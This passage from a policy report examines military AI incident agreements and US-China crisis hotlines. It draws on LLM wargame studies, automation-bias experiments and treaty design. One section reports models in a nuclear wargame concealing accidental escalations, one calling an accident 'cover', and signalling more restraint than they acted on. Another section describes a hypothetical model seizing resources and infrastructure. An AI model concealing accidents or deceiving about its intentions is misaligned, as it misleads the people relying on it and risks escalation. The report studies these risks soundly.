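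The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams in the same scenario, with 80 games for each version of the set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. Expert teams that had chosen to de-escalate before the misfire had a 65 per cent chance of acting aggressively afterwards, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4's simulated teams and about 85 per cent for those of the other two models.

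The simulated discussions were also poor substitutes for real ones. The imaginary team members rarely disagreed, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their decisions. A commander who asked one of these models to simulate a debate among advisers would have seen little real disagreement.

China's attitude significantly affected the choices of both the experts and the models. This gives some support to crisis communication, since a government can use messages to tell its rival what it wants. But players learned what China wanted from the game itself, and no team had to convince a Chinese team that the misfire was an accident.

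### Accidents that the models kept quiet

A later study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), built such accidents into its game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides chose from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also signalled what it intended to do, and could lie. The opponent saw the signal only on the next turn, along with the move itself.

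Once a side was at least threatening to use nuclear weapons, each of its moves had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. That side then received a notice of the accident and a prompt to consider telling its opponent, which saw only the more severe move. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that a move had been unintended.

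In some of their written reasoning, the models treated silence about accidents as an advantage. Claude wrote that its own accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Nobody had told opponents that these events were accidents, and the opponents interpreted them as deliberate aggression.

Payne suggests that the models may have judged ambiguity to be in their interest, or may be bad at this kind of communication. The rules of the game probably contributed, because territory shifted towards whichever side made the more severe move and the scoring gave no credit for honesty. Several scenarios also included warnings that backing down would make leaders look weak. The same rules may help explain why no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

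Real governments can have similar reasons for silence, as India did after it accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022. Payne's result therefore modestly supports a duty to report accidents, because if using the communication line is optional, the side that benefits from ambiguity can choose to stay silent. The result is also a reason not to let an AI adviser decide whether to send the report.

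In two games, GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war by accident. Each time, it chose a less severe nuclear option, but the game's rules raised its move to the maximum, and no message could have undone the attack.

The signals were often misleading. Gemini's moves matched its signals half the time, and the other two models' moves matched theirs 72 to 75 per cent of the time. Claude's moves matched 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but in the range from a nuclear demonstration to a first limited strike, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Opponents still rated its signals highly credible in about half of their assessments.

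Opponents could also be too sceptical. In one game Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as a bluff shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked. Opponents de-escalated after only 27 per cent of the 285 explicit conditional threats that Payne counted. Explaining an accident is different from making a threat, though, and because the models sent no such explanations, the study cannot show whether opponents would have believed one.

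### How much depends on the set-up

Two studies from August 2026 tested how much a model's choices depend on how the question is asked. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying the country the model advised and some of the wording. They asked each version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

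A staff officer who asked such a model only once could get a misleading idea of its advice. Asking repeatedly would show how much its answers vary, but a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (about 31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect, of at most about 8 percentage points.

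Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, compared results across languages. Nine models advised a fictional nuclear power on the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, the nuclear power was already winning, so a nuclear strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose a strike in 40 per cent of the English runs, but in none of the Japanese ones.

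Most of the difference came from the language the model reasoned in. When Touchent told Claude to write all its analysis in English, its launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. With the same English prompt but told to reason in Japanese, Claude launched in 37 per cent of runs. Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of language. Touchent did not test Chinese or Russian, so the study cannot show whether American, Chinese and Russian officers would get different advice from the same model.

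GPT-5.2 took part in both of these studies and in Payne's, with very different results:

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single choice among five levels of force | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A contest of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A contest of 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
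| Touchent | The last move of a game, with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because a long game offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question. Payne's games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference between the two kinds of game. Still, the figures vary too widely for any one of them to describe GPT-5.2's general tendency to use nuclear weapons. Its choice depended heavily on what it was told about winning, losing and retaliation.

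A government therefore cannot learn much about its rival's AI advice by testing the same model at home. It would also need to know the rival's instructions, language and list of options, which armed forces keep secret. Companies replace models every few months, so even an accurate test would soon be out of date. A headquarters would also use a model alongside staff, doctrine and classified information, which these experiments left out. Experienced staff might reject a reckless option, but they might also give it more authority by passing it on.

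A fixed list of options can understate how often a model would recommend talking. Jensen and colleagues did not offer private signalling or a request for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All of those 14 arms control answers proposed conditional cooperation. A military that wants its software to suggest calling the other side should include that option in the list.

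### How people use AI advice

The AI systems that armed forces use to find targets and plan operations mostly advise people, so their effect depends on whether people follow the advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and were told it came from either an AI system or a human analyst. They could then keep or change their answer.

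Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officers trust it more than they should, though the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

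Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because it includes both people who corrected a mistake after good advice and people who abandoned a right answer after bad advice. The participants were also ordinary adults who faced no consequences for shooting down the wrong plane.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. According to the paper's summary tables, the cadets switched in 14 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 23 per cent. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but that description made almost no difference to the civilians.

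Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps people judge when to trust AI. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, who did little better than guessing. People who are good at identifying aircraft have less reason to change their minds, whatever their training in AI. The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets did, when fewer people had used tools such as ChatGPT.

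Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept this. Training the crew simply to distrust machines would not have helped.

Neither survey included a message from the other side, so neither measured how people weigh such a message against an AI's assessment. During an AI incident, an officer might read on a screen that an attack was probably deliberate while the rival government insisted over the hotline that it was an accident. The officer would have to decide whether to believe the rival, despite its obvious reason to lie, over an AI system with a good record. How people make that decision matters more to a crisis-communication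 agreement than how they identify aircraft.

### How to test a hotline

No published experiment seems to test whether a hotline reduces escalation when AI is involved. A loosely related study, *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), simulated a town populated by AI agents. Agents that had non-hostile contact with members of another group were less hostile afterwards. But the agents played townspeople rather than governments, and friendly contact is much easier than explaining an attack over a hotline.

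A better test would put officers and officials in two teams, each leading one side of a crisis with help from an AI adviser. Partway through, one side's drone would fire on the other side's ship. This would be an accident in some games, while in others the organisers would tell the team with the drone that its government had ordered the attack and wanted to pass it off as a malfunction. The test needs the deliberate attacks because a hotline that made people believe every excuse could do more harm than good.

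The organisers would randomly assign each game to one of three arrangements: no direct line, a line that either team may use, or a line with a duty to report accidents within a fixed time. They would record whether and how quickly the owners sent a message, and whether the other team retaliated. They would also ask the other team, before and after any message, how likely it thought an accident was. Running some games without AI advisers would show whether the advice changed the result. In others, the adviser could contradict the rival's message.

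The main obstacle is the number of people needed. Suppose that half of the teams retaliate after an accident if there is no line, and 30 per cent do if there is one. Researchers would need about 93 games with a line and 93 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With two teams per game, that is 372 teams, nearly eight times as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited, or more than 1,600 people if the teams were the same size as theirs. The other comparisons would require more people.

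Researchers could have language models play thousands of these games cheaply, then use the results to choose which versions to try with people. They would first need to change the scoring so that a side could gain from calming its opponent as well as from frightening it. They would still need to check the results with human teams, because even the models that most resembled Lamparth's experts responded differently to the misfire.

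## Choosing the legal form and deciding what must be reported

Whoever drafts an agreement on AI incidents must choose its legal form and define which systems it covers and which events a party must report. The definition of reportable events matters most. A promise to report "AI malfunctions" would help little in the first hours of many incidents, because the operator would not yet know whether anything had malfunctioned. If governments instead promised to report unintended events that the other side could mistake for an attack, operators could report sooner and would have fewer messages to send.

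### The published proposals

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), and several later proposals build on it. The agreement would consist mainly of rules of conduct for autonomous ships and aircraft, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, the old rules on which ships a captain could attack in wartime and how to treat the crews, because captains far from home had to act on their own, as autonomous craft do now. Although a rival cannot inspect a drone's software, it can judge from the drone's behavior whether its operator is keeping to the rules. Horowitz and Scharre would add information about deployments in disputed areas, consultations between the militaries and possibly a hotline.

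They also warn that such rules collapse if violating them brings an advantage. In the First World War, submarines could not follow prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

Ruhl gives priority to agreeing on messages. His proposed "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" would be modeled on the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, and could also require notice of major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. He argues that some accidents will happen despite efforts to prevent them, and that the two governments could agree on messages without settling their dispute over advanced chips.

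A workshop hosted by OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, considered a wider set of measures, including hotlines and sharing information about incidents. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) report in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that participants preferred flexible measures because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The participants did not settle which kinds of model behaviour would count as an "incident".

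Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, offers a way of analysing crises rather than a draft agreement. The Brookings Institution published it in November 2025 with replies from American and Chinese experts. Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases:

1. Initiation: a system fails, or a government decides to use it in a provocative or dangerous way.
2. Action: the system does something.
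3. Effect: the action harms people, infrastructure, armed forces or the environment.
4. Response: the injured state limits the damage, fights back or retaliates.

She aims to help the two governments agree on which dangers to tackle first. No accepted method exists for estimating how likely any kind of AI crisis is, so she suggests that the governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or start with the systems closest to military use. A drafter can also use the phases to decide when the duty to send a message should begin.

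None of these proposals has been tested in a real crisis, and the research behind them is thin. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether an autonomous incidents agreement was feasible. At the workshop that followed, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. Ruhl discloses that he manages the fund that paid for the study, so the apparent agreement among these writers comes partly from a small circle. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and that an autonomous version would work best in peacetime.

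### Four legal forms

Two governments can conclude a binding agreement, sign a non-binding memorandum, add an annex to a text they already have, or declare that their existing communication lines cover AI incidents.

| Form | Speed | Secrecy | Approval in the United States | When leaders change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | Months to years | Normally public | Often the president alone; a formal treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate | Continues until a party withdraws |
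| Non-binding memorandum | Usually months | Easier to keep confidential | No vote | A successor may ignore it |
| Annex to an existing text | Fast if both sides still use that text | Usually follows the main text | Usually no vote | Lasts as long as the main text |
| Shared statement | Days, at a summit | Public | No vote | Easily forgotten |

A binding agreement can be reached quickly. US presidents concluded the hotline memorandum and the agreements of 1971, 1972 and 1988 without a Senate vote. The hotline memorandum took six months from the first US proposal to signature, but the Incidents at Sea Agreement took about four years.

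A memorandum can also stall. In September 2026 the US and Chinese militaries agreed to sign one on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). By mid-November disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by the Russian magazine Profile.

The usual argument for a non-binding text is that governments will accept it. Persi Paoli and Afina write in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025) that geopolitical conditions make new treaties hard to negotiate. Shoker and colleagues add that a reluctant government risks less of its reputation on a voluntary measure, and that the parties can start small and change the text easily. Being able to change the text is important for AI because a list of covered systems could be out of date within a year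 or two.

A non-binding agreement is easy to change but also easy to abandon. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) note in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that non-binding measures need no approval from Congress and that a government can revoke them to protest against a rival's behaviour. Governments are most likely to protest when relations are bad, which is also when they most need a crisis line.

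A memorandum between armed forces is easier to keep secret than a treaty. The United Nations Charter requires member states to register their treaties, which the UN then publishes. Since 2023, US law has also required the government to report many non-binding texts to Congress, but it exempts those made under the Defense Department's authority. The parties may have good reasons to keep radio frequencies, office contacts and lists of systems confidential. They could put these details in a confidential annex and publish the duties, so that outsiders can see if a government breaks them.

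Adding an annex to an existing agreement saves the parties from renegotiating what they have already settled. The United States and China agreed a memorandum on encounters in 2014 and added rules for aircraft within a year. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (2026), Godek and Elmgren propose adapting the 1998 maritime agreement and the defence telephone link to cover military AI. But an annex has all the weaknesses of the main text, and both the maritime agreement and the telephone link depend on contacts between defence ministries that China has repeatedly suspended.

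A shared statement is the quickest option. As an alternative to a new hotline, Ruhl suggests a statement in which the two governments explicitly agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines. This would remove any doubt about whether AI is a proper subject for a call, but it would not make the lines faster. The US–China defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Elmgren and Koh (2026), in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

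For China, the political authority behind a text probably matters more than its legal status, because officers may have to wait for their leaders before replying. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), says this may take days. Even under a binding agreement, officers might send no message in the first hour unless their leaders have endorsed a text that lets them send a basic report.

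Staff turnover is the main threat to continuity on the American side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that much of the US bureaucracy's leadership changes every four years. It argues that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies have the expertise and authority to follow up. Permanent offices and a yearly meeting would reduce this problem, whatever the legal form.

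A binding text would be the best choice if Washington and Beijing would accept one within about a year, because officials could cite it to keep meetings from being postponed. In 1980, a Pentagon lawyer could argue against postponing the Incidents at Sea review because the United States had a duty to attend. If a binding text would take much longer, the two governments should sign a government-level memorandum and declare in the meantime that existing communication lines cover AI incidents. In either case, the list of reportable events belongs in an annex that officials can update at the yearly meeting.

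### Which systems to cover

Even an agreement that covers only armed forces should include AI systems other than weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. If diplomats borrowed the directive's definition, they would leave out some of the AI that most affects decisions to use force.

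The opposite problem is that neither side could check whether an incident met a definition based on AI. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who replied to Sisson, calls this "double distinguishability". AI software with military uses sits on both civilian and military networks, and an observer can rarely tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not. A government could therefore avoid a duty to report "AI incidents" by classifying an embarrassing accident as something else.

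Ruhl wants the agreement to cover civilian AI too. He imagines a third country's leading laboratory training an advanced model that starts accumulating resources on stock markets and tries to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. China learns of it first, and the two powers may have only minutes to act together. Elmgren and Koh add the theft of a frontier model by criminals, and a compromised AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries. Each of these events could look like an attack by a state, even though no military commander would be responsible for it.

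Elmgren and Koh would have civilian agencies run the channel because political disputes disrupt military contacts especially easily. In one option they describe, the US State Department would work with the government's AI testing centre, and China's foreign ministry would work with the country's internet regulator. These offices would be much better than a naval headquarters at judging the danger from a stolen model, but worse at explaining within minutes why a drone was approaching a frigate.

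A civilian agreement could also lead to disputes that a military one would avoid. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep export controls, open-source policy and access to US models out of the AI talks. They think the talks should remain an exchange of technical practices, without a negotiated deal. Lonergan points out that China also sees AI as a risk to the security of the Communist Party. China might therefore want to report, or complain about, events that the United States regards as free speech.

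Two texts would suit these differences better than one. The military text would cover events involving armed forces, and the civilian text would cover dangerous models outside the armed forces. Some incidents will fall under both, for example if a company's software agent enters a military network. Each office should therefore have to accept messages that belong to the other and pass them on at once.

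### Cause or effect

A trigger based on cause requires a report when an AI system malfunctions, so the duty begins in what Sisson calls the initiation phase. A trigger based on effect requires a report when an unintended event could look hostile to the other side. That duty begins once the system has visibly done something, even if it has not yet harmed anyone.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a US uncrewed boat turns towards a Chinese frigate, speeds up and stops responding to its operators. By 2:10 the operators know where the boat is, that nobody ordered the turn and that the frigate's crew can see the boat, but they do not know the cause. The boat's model may have misclassified the frigate as a supply ship, a sensor may have failed, someone may be jamming the link, a hacker may have taken control, or a technician may have entered the wrong coordinates.

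The operators have to report at 2:10 under an effect-based trigger. With a cause-based trigger, the duty to report arises only after engineers have recovered the boat and studied its records, which could take weeks, and it may never arise if the boat sinks.

Investigators do not always find the cause, either. Sisson's list of technical failures includes model errors that nobody can identify. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese experts who replied to her, suggests logging such cases whenever a system's decision differs sharply from what its operators expected. Like an effect-based trigger, his approach records the unexpected behaviour before anyone has explained it.

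In other cases nothing has malfunctioned. Horowitz and Scharre warn that an autonomous system may follow its programming correctly and still do something its commander would not have wanted. In one of the six crisis paths described earlier, two patrol drones keep reacting to each other, and both could be working as designed. A government could then honestly say it had no malfunction to report while the drones were moving towards a fight.

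People and machines can also share the blame, and writers still disagree about the Vincennes. Unlike Kahn and colleagues, Shoker and colleagues write that the ship's combat system first misidentified the Iranian airliner and later corrected the error. Both accounts also blame the crew. An effect-based report would have needed only the undisputed fact that the ship destroyed a civilian airliner.

Effect-based triggers require one side to judge how an event looks to the other, and inadvertent escalation happens because people judge this badly. The parties can reduce the problem by listing events that must always be reported, such as crossing an agreed boundary, coming within a set distance of the other side's ships, switching on a targeting radar or firing. The operator would then need judgement only for events not on the list.

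Some definitions specify both a cause and an effect. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Including "unexpected behaviour" is useful because an operator can recognise it before knowing the cause. But the required effect sets too high a threshold for a military agreement. A drone that points a targeting radar at a warship has not yet hurt anyone or called for a large-scale response, but the warship's captain may have less than a minute to decide whether to shoot.

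### A sample clause

The main duty fits into two sentences:

> Each Party shall notify the other when it has reason to believe that a craft, weapon or computer system it operates has caused an event that its commanders did not intend and that the other Party could notice and mistake for a hostile act. It shall send a first notice giving the time and place of the event and the type of system within 30 minutes of forming that belief, whether or not it knows the cause.

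"Shall" suits a binding agreement, but lawyers usually write "will" or "intends to" in a non-binding memorandum. The 30 minutes are a starting point for negotiation. They run from when the operator has reason to believe something has happened, because a craft may be out of contact when it goes wrong.

Because the clause does not mention AI, an operator doesn't have to find out whether a model was responsible, and a government can't escape the duty to report by denying that one was. The clause would have covered India's accidental missile launch in 2022, which as far as anyone knows had nothing to do with AI. If the two governments want AI in the text for political reasons, they can mention it in the title.

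"Event" works better than "act" in the clause. US commanders ordered the 1999 strike that destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, so a lawyer could argue that the act was intentional. But the commanders did not intend to destroy an embassy, so a clause on unintended events would cover its destruction.

The word "commanders" is less satisfactory. If a captain rams a rival's ship without permission, a commander intended it, even though the government did not. Adding "or authorise" after "intend" would cover this case.

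The clause would not clearly have covered the false alarm of November 1979, because officers ordered the US fighters to take off. A drafter could add a second trigger for when one side raises its forces' readiness and then discovers that the warning was false. The drafter could start from the 1971 duty to report warning-system events.

The clause also would not cover a strike that a commander ordered on bad AI advice and that hit its intended target, because the commander intended the strike.

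### How many reports to expect

The number of reports depends heavily on which events must be reported. Suppose one side flies or sails 2,000 uncrewed sorties a month near its rival, and in one of every 200 the craft does something its operators did not expect. A rule that covered every such anomaly would produce 120 reports a year. If the rival could notice one anomaly in 20, a rule that covered only those would produce six.

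The real figures are secret and would vary with the type of craft, the weather and the distance between the two sides. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Illustrative case | Anomalies a month | Reports a month if every anomaly counts | Reports a month if only visible ones count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Crisis: the rival could notice one anomaly in four | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
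| Ten times as many sorties | 100 | 100 | 5 |

In a crisis the two sides operate closer together and watch each other more carefully, so the narrower rule would produce more reports when they matter most, but one office could still handle them. If the number of sorties grew tenfold, the broader rule would produce more than three reports a day from one side alone.

A month without a report would be weak evidence that a side was hiding something. If visible anomalies occur independently, on average once every two months, about 61 per cent of months will have none. Six months in a row without a report would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, which would be a reason to ask questions at the yearly meeting. But each side would have to guess the other's rate, so even a long gap would be only a hint of concealment.

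### Over-reporting, silence and secrecy

Too many reports would make the important ones easier to miss. A duty officer who reads three harmless notices a day may not react quickly to the one about a drone that has opened fire. Frequent notices would also help a government that wanted to disguise a deliberate probe as an accident, since one more notice would attract little attention. Harmless anomalies are better suited to the yearly meeting, where each side could describe the types of failure it had seen without giving dates or places.

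If there were too few reports, staff would get little practice. Regular tests, or the non-emergency exchanges that Elmgren and Koh propose, would give them that practice without encouraging officers to report trivial faults.

A duty to report also changes how a rival interprets silence. If one side usually reports its accidents, the other has more reason to treat an unreported attack as deliberate. This encourages honest reporting, but it is dangerous when the operator does not know what its own system has done, because the side under attack may notice first and conclude from the silence that the attack was intentional.

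The agreement should therefore let a party ask about a suspicious event, and it should require a quick answer even if that answer contains no explanation. AsiaOne reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a military AI hotline on which a government could say that an event was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. An operator can truthfully say "under investigation" within minutes. A government could also use that answer to stall after a deliberate attack, which is another reason to set a deadline for the fuller reply.

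Each report may also reveal military secrets, such as where a craft was, how quickly its operators noticed a problem or where jamming had cut their link. Horowitz adds that sharing information about AI systems could help a rival make its own more reliable, and therefore more effective in war. However, Shoker and colleagues (2024) argue that a claim of malfunction may be more believable if the operator had already disclosed the flaw that caused it, but few armed forces will tell a rival how their weapons fail.

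The effect-based trigger reveals little, because it mostly concerns events the rival could see anyway. A notice should describe the craft by an agreed category, such as "uncrewed surface craft", and need not name the model or its software. The 1988 launch notices similarly protect the position of submarines.

Operators will sometimes guess wrongly about what the rival can see. In the illustrative case, 9.5 of the ten monthly anomalies are invisible to the rival. If operators mistakenly thought a tenth of those were visible, they would send almost one unnecessary report a month, and about two-thirds of their reports would reveal something the rival had missed. Armed forces will probably respond by reporting only when they are sure the rival has noticed, which would delay some of the most useful messages.

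A duty to report incidents harms the operator most when the craft's presence is itself a secret. If an uncrewed submarine collides with a rival's cable or ship, the rival may know that something happened but not who was responsible. A truthful notice would reveal that the operator had a submarine there. US negotiators insisted on excluding encounters between submarines from the 1972 agreement, and both sides would probably want a similar exception for uncrewed ones. The text should state this exception openly, because a duty that both navies secretly plan to ignore would make their other reports harder to trust.

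## Sending a message that arrives in time and is believed

Once two governments have agreed what to report, each must get its reports to the right people on the other side before they respond, and convince them the reports are true. In most AI incidents, a well-prepared communication line would be fast enough to influence the other side's response, though often too slow to prevent the first clash. Convincing the other side is harder, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also call the attack an accident.

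### Text or voice

A telephone call lets two people question each other and hear each other's tone. In autumn 2020, US officials learned that the Chinese military feared an American attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, reportedly used the defence telephone link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. According to Ruhl, he promised to call before any US attack. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, call this a success and partly credit unofficial US-Chinese contacts, which had alerted the Pentagon to China's fears. But no weapon had gone astray, and the Chinese side wanted to hear from Washington.

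Text is better than a call for the first report of an AI incident. It leaves an exact record, gives translators something to work from and needs very little bandwidth. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior Chinese official who talks directly to a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence. They cite Ruhl's suggestion that a text line could let such an official acknowledge a message without formally replying. But the recipient of a text cannot ask questions immediately, so either side should be able to request a call after the first message.

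An acknowledgement tells the sender that the link works and that any further silence is a choice, but it does not guarantee cooperation. When a Chinese vessel seized a US uncrewed underwater craft in 2016, its crew acknowledged American radio messages asking for the craft's return and then ignored them. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* argues that when Beijing does not answer, its leaders see no immediate threat of escalation. Even if that is usually right, Washington could infer this from silence only if it knew that its message had arrived.

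### Who sends and who answers

Leaders have the most authority but can be hard to reach. On 11 September 2001, the White House struggled to contact President George W. Bush aboard Air Force One. *To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022) reports that Russian President Vladimir Putin was worried about the higher alert level of US forces and wanted reassurance from Bush, who could not respond.

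A line between defence ministers has a different weakness with China. Dong Jun, the defence minister when China Brief examined the system, had no real decision-making power and did not belong to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. At a much lower level, Chinese and Indian brigade and battalion commanders have at least six hotlines along their disputed border. China Brief describes these as the only Chinese lines that work without a 48-hour procedure for arranging calls. Local commanders know the ground and can stop a scuffle, but they could not say whether a software fault affected a whole fleet of drones.

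Regional headquarters would be a good compromise for incidents at sea. The operations centre of US Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii could exchange messages with those of China's Southern and Eastern Theatre Commands. Every message should also go to the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, so that the capitals know about the incident without having to relay the first report. China had no such theatre-level line when China Brief surveyed its hotlines, but the heads of Indo-Pacific Command and the Southern Theatre Command spoke in September 2024.

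Civilian incidents need different offices. The US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center has a director from the State Department and a senior military officer as deputy. Elmgren and Koh suggest a similar centre for AI, with a deputy from the government's AI testing centre. Its Chinese counterpart could be the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, whose formal work already includes AI, according to AsiaOne. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not specify offices or response times.

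A duty officer with standing permission to report basic facts could send the first notice on an agreed template. The template could offer Tianjiao Jiang's three descriptions of the event: accidental, unauthorised or under investigation. The officer should also be able to ask the relevant commander to pull back similar craft. Admitting fault, offering compensation and explaining the cause can wait for someone more senior.

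A duty officer who doesn't know about a secret operation could sincerely deny an attack that another part of the government had ordered. The first notice should therefore state only what the officer has checked, for example that Indo-Pacific Command did not order the approach. A senior official with access to secret programmes could then issue a denial on behalf of the whole government.

Chinese units have a political commissar who shares authority with the commander. China Brief suggests involving commissars in crisis management. If a commissar served on every shift and witnessed each exchange, the duty officer would have less reason to fear being accused of dealing privately with foreigners.

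### How lines fail

Walker and Wehsener group the failures of crisis lines into poor operation and upkeep, accidents, deliberate attacks, and institutional habits that keep people from using them. In an accidental failure in 1961, Strategic Air Command lost its link to the US air defence headquarters and contact with three missile warning sites, and did not know whether an attack had begun. It had back-up circuits, but they ran through the same relay station in Colorado.

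Several links are much safer than one only if they fail independently. If three independent links each have a 90 per cent chance of working in a crisis, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one will work. But if all three pass through the same station, and it has a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance of a message getting through cannot exceed 90 per cent. A good arrangement would combine a cable, a satellite and a radio link, with separate equipment and power supplies.

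Armed forces often attack enemy communications at the start of a war, and a crisis line may share cables or satellites with the systems they want to destroy. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) quotes Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, observing in 1987 that the Washington–Moscow hotline could work in a nuclear war only if each side spared the other's capital. *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025) also warns of weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.

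Jamming drowns a signal in noise, but a short text can get through more easily than a voice call because the transmitter can send it slowly and repeat each part. The parties could also promise not to attack the line and to tell their own planners which links to spare. These promises would not protect the line from a third country that wanted to stop them from talking.

Neglect is a more ordinary danger. During the September 11 attacks, the US air defence headquarters asked three times for someone from the civil aviation agency to join an emergency conference call. Walker and Wehsener quote an account in which a representative joined 14 minutes after the first request but knew nothing about the emergency procedures of either organisation.

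Regular messages would help prevent such failures. The US and Russian risk reduction centres exchange messages daily, according to Steins. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". If an automatic test runs once a day, a broken link will go unnoticed for 12 hours on average, and hourly tests cut that to 30 minutes. Staff also need to practise with realistic incidents, at night, with the usual contact absent and the main link switched off. Every drill message must be clearly marked, because a training scenario caused the American false alarm of 1979.

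### CATALINK

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, has developed an unusually detailed design for a communication line that could survive an attack. Its CATALINK system would connect the leaders of nuclear-armed states and supplement their existing hotlines. The idea came from a workshop at Stanford in January 2019, where Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, suggested using newer methods of securing hardware and software.

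The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* and the Nautilus Institute describe a system that would work as follows:

1. Before any crisis, the governments exchange secret encryption keys in person.
2. The sender types a short text into a "Puck", a small computer with no other purpose, which encrypts it.
3. A second device, the "Broker", chooses a route.
4. A permanently active network of relays carries the message by satellite, cable or radio. If one relay fails, another can take over.
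5. The recipient's Puck decrypts the message, and only then does the sender get a read receipt.

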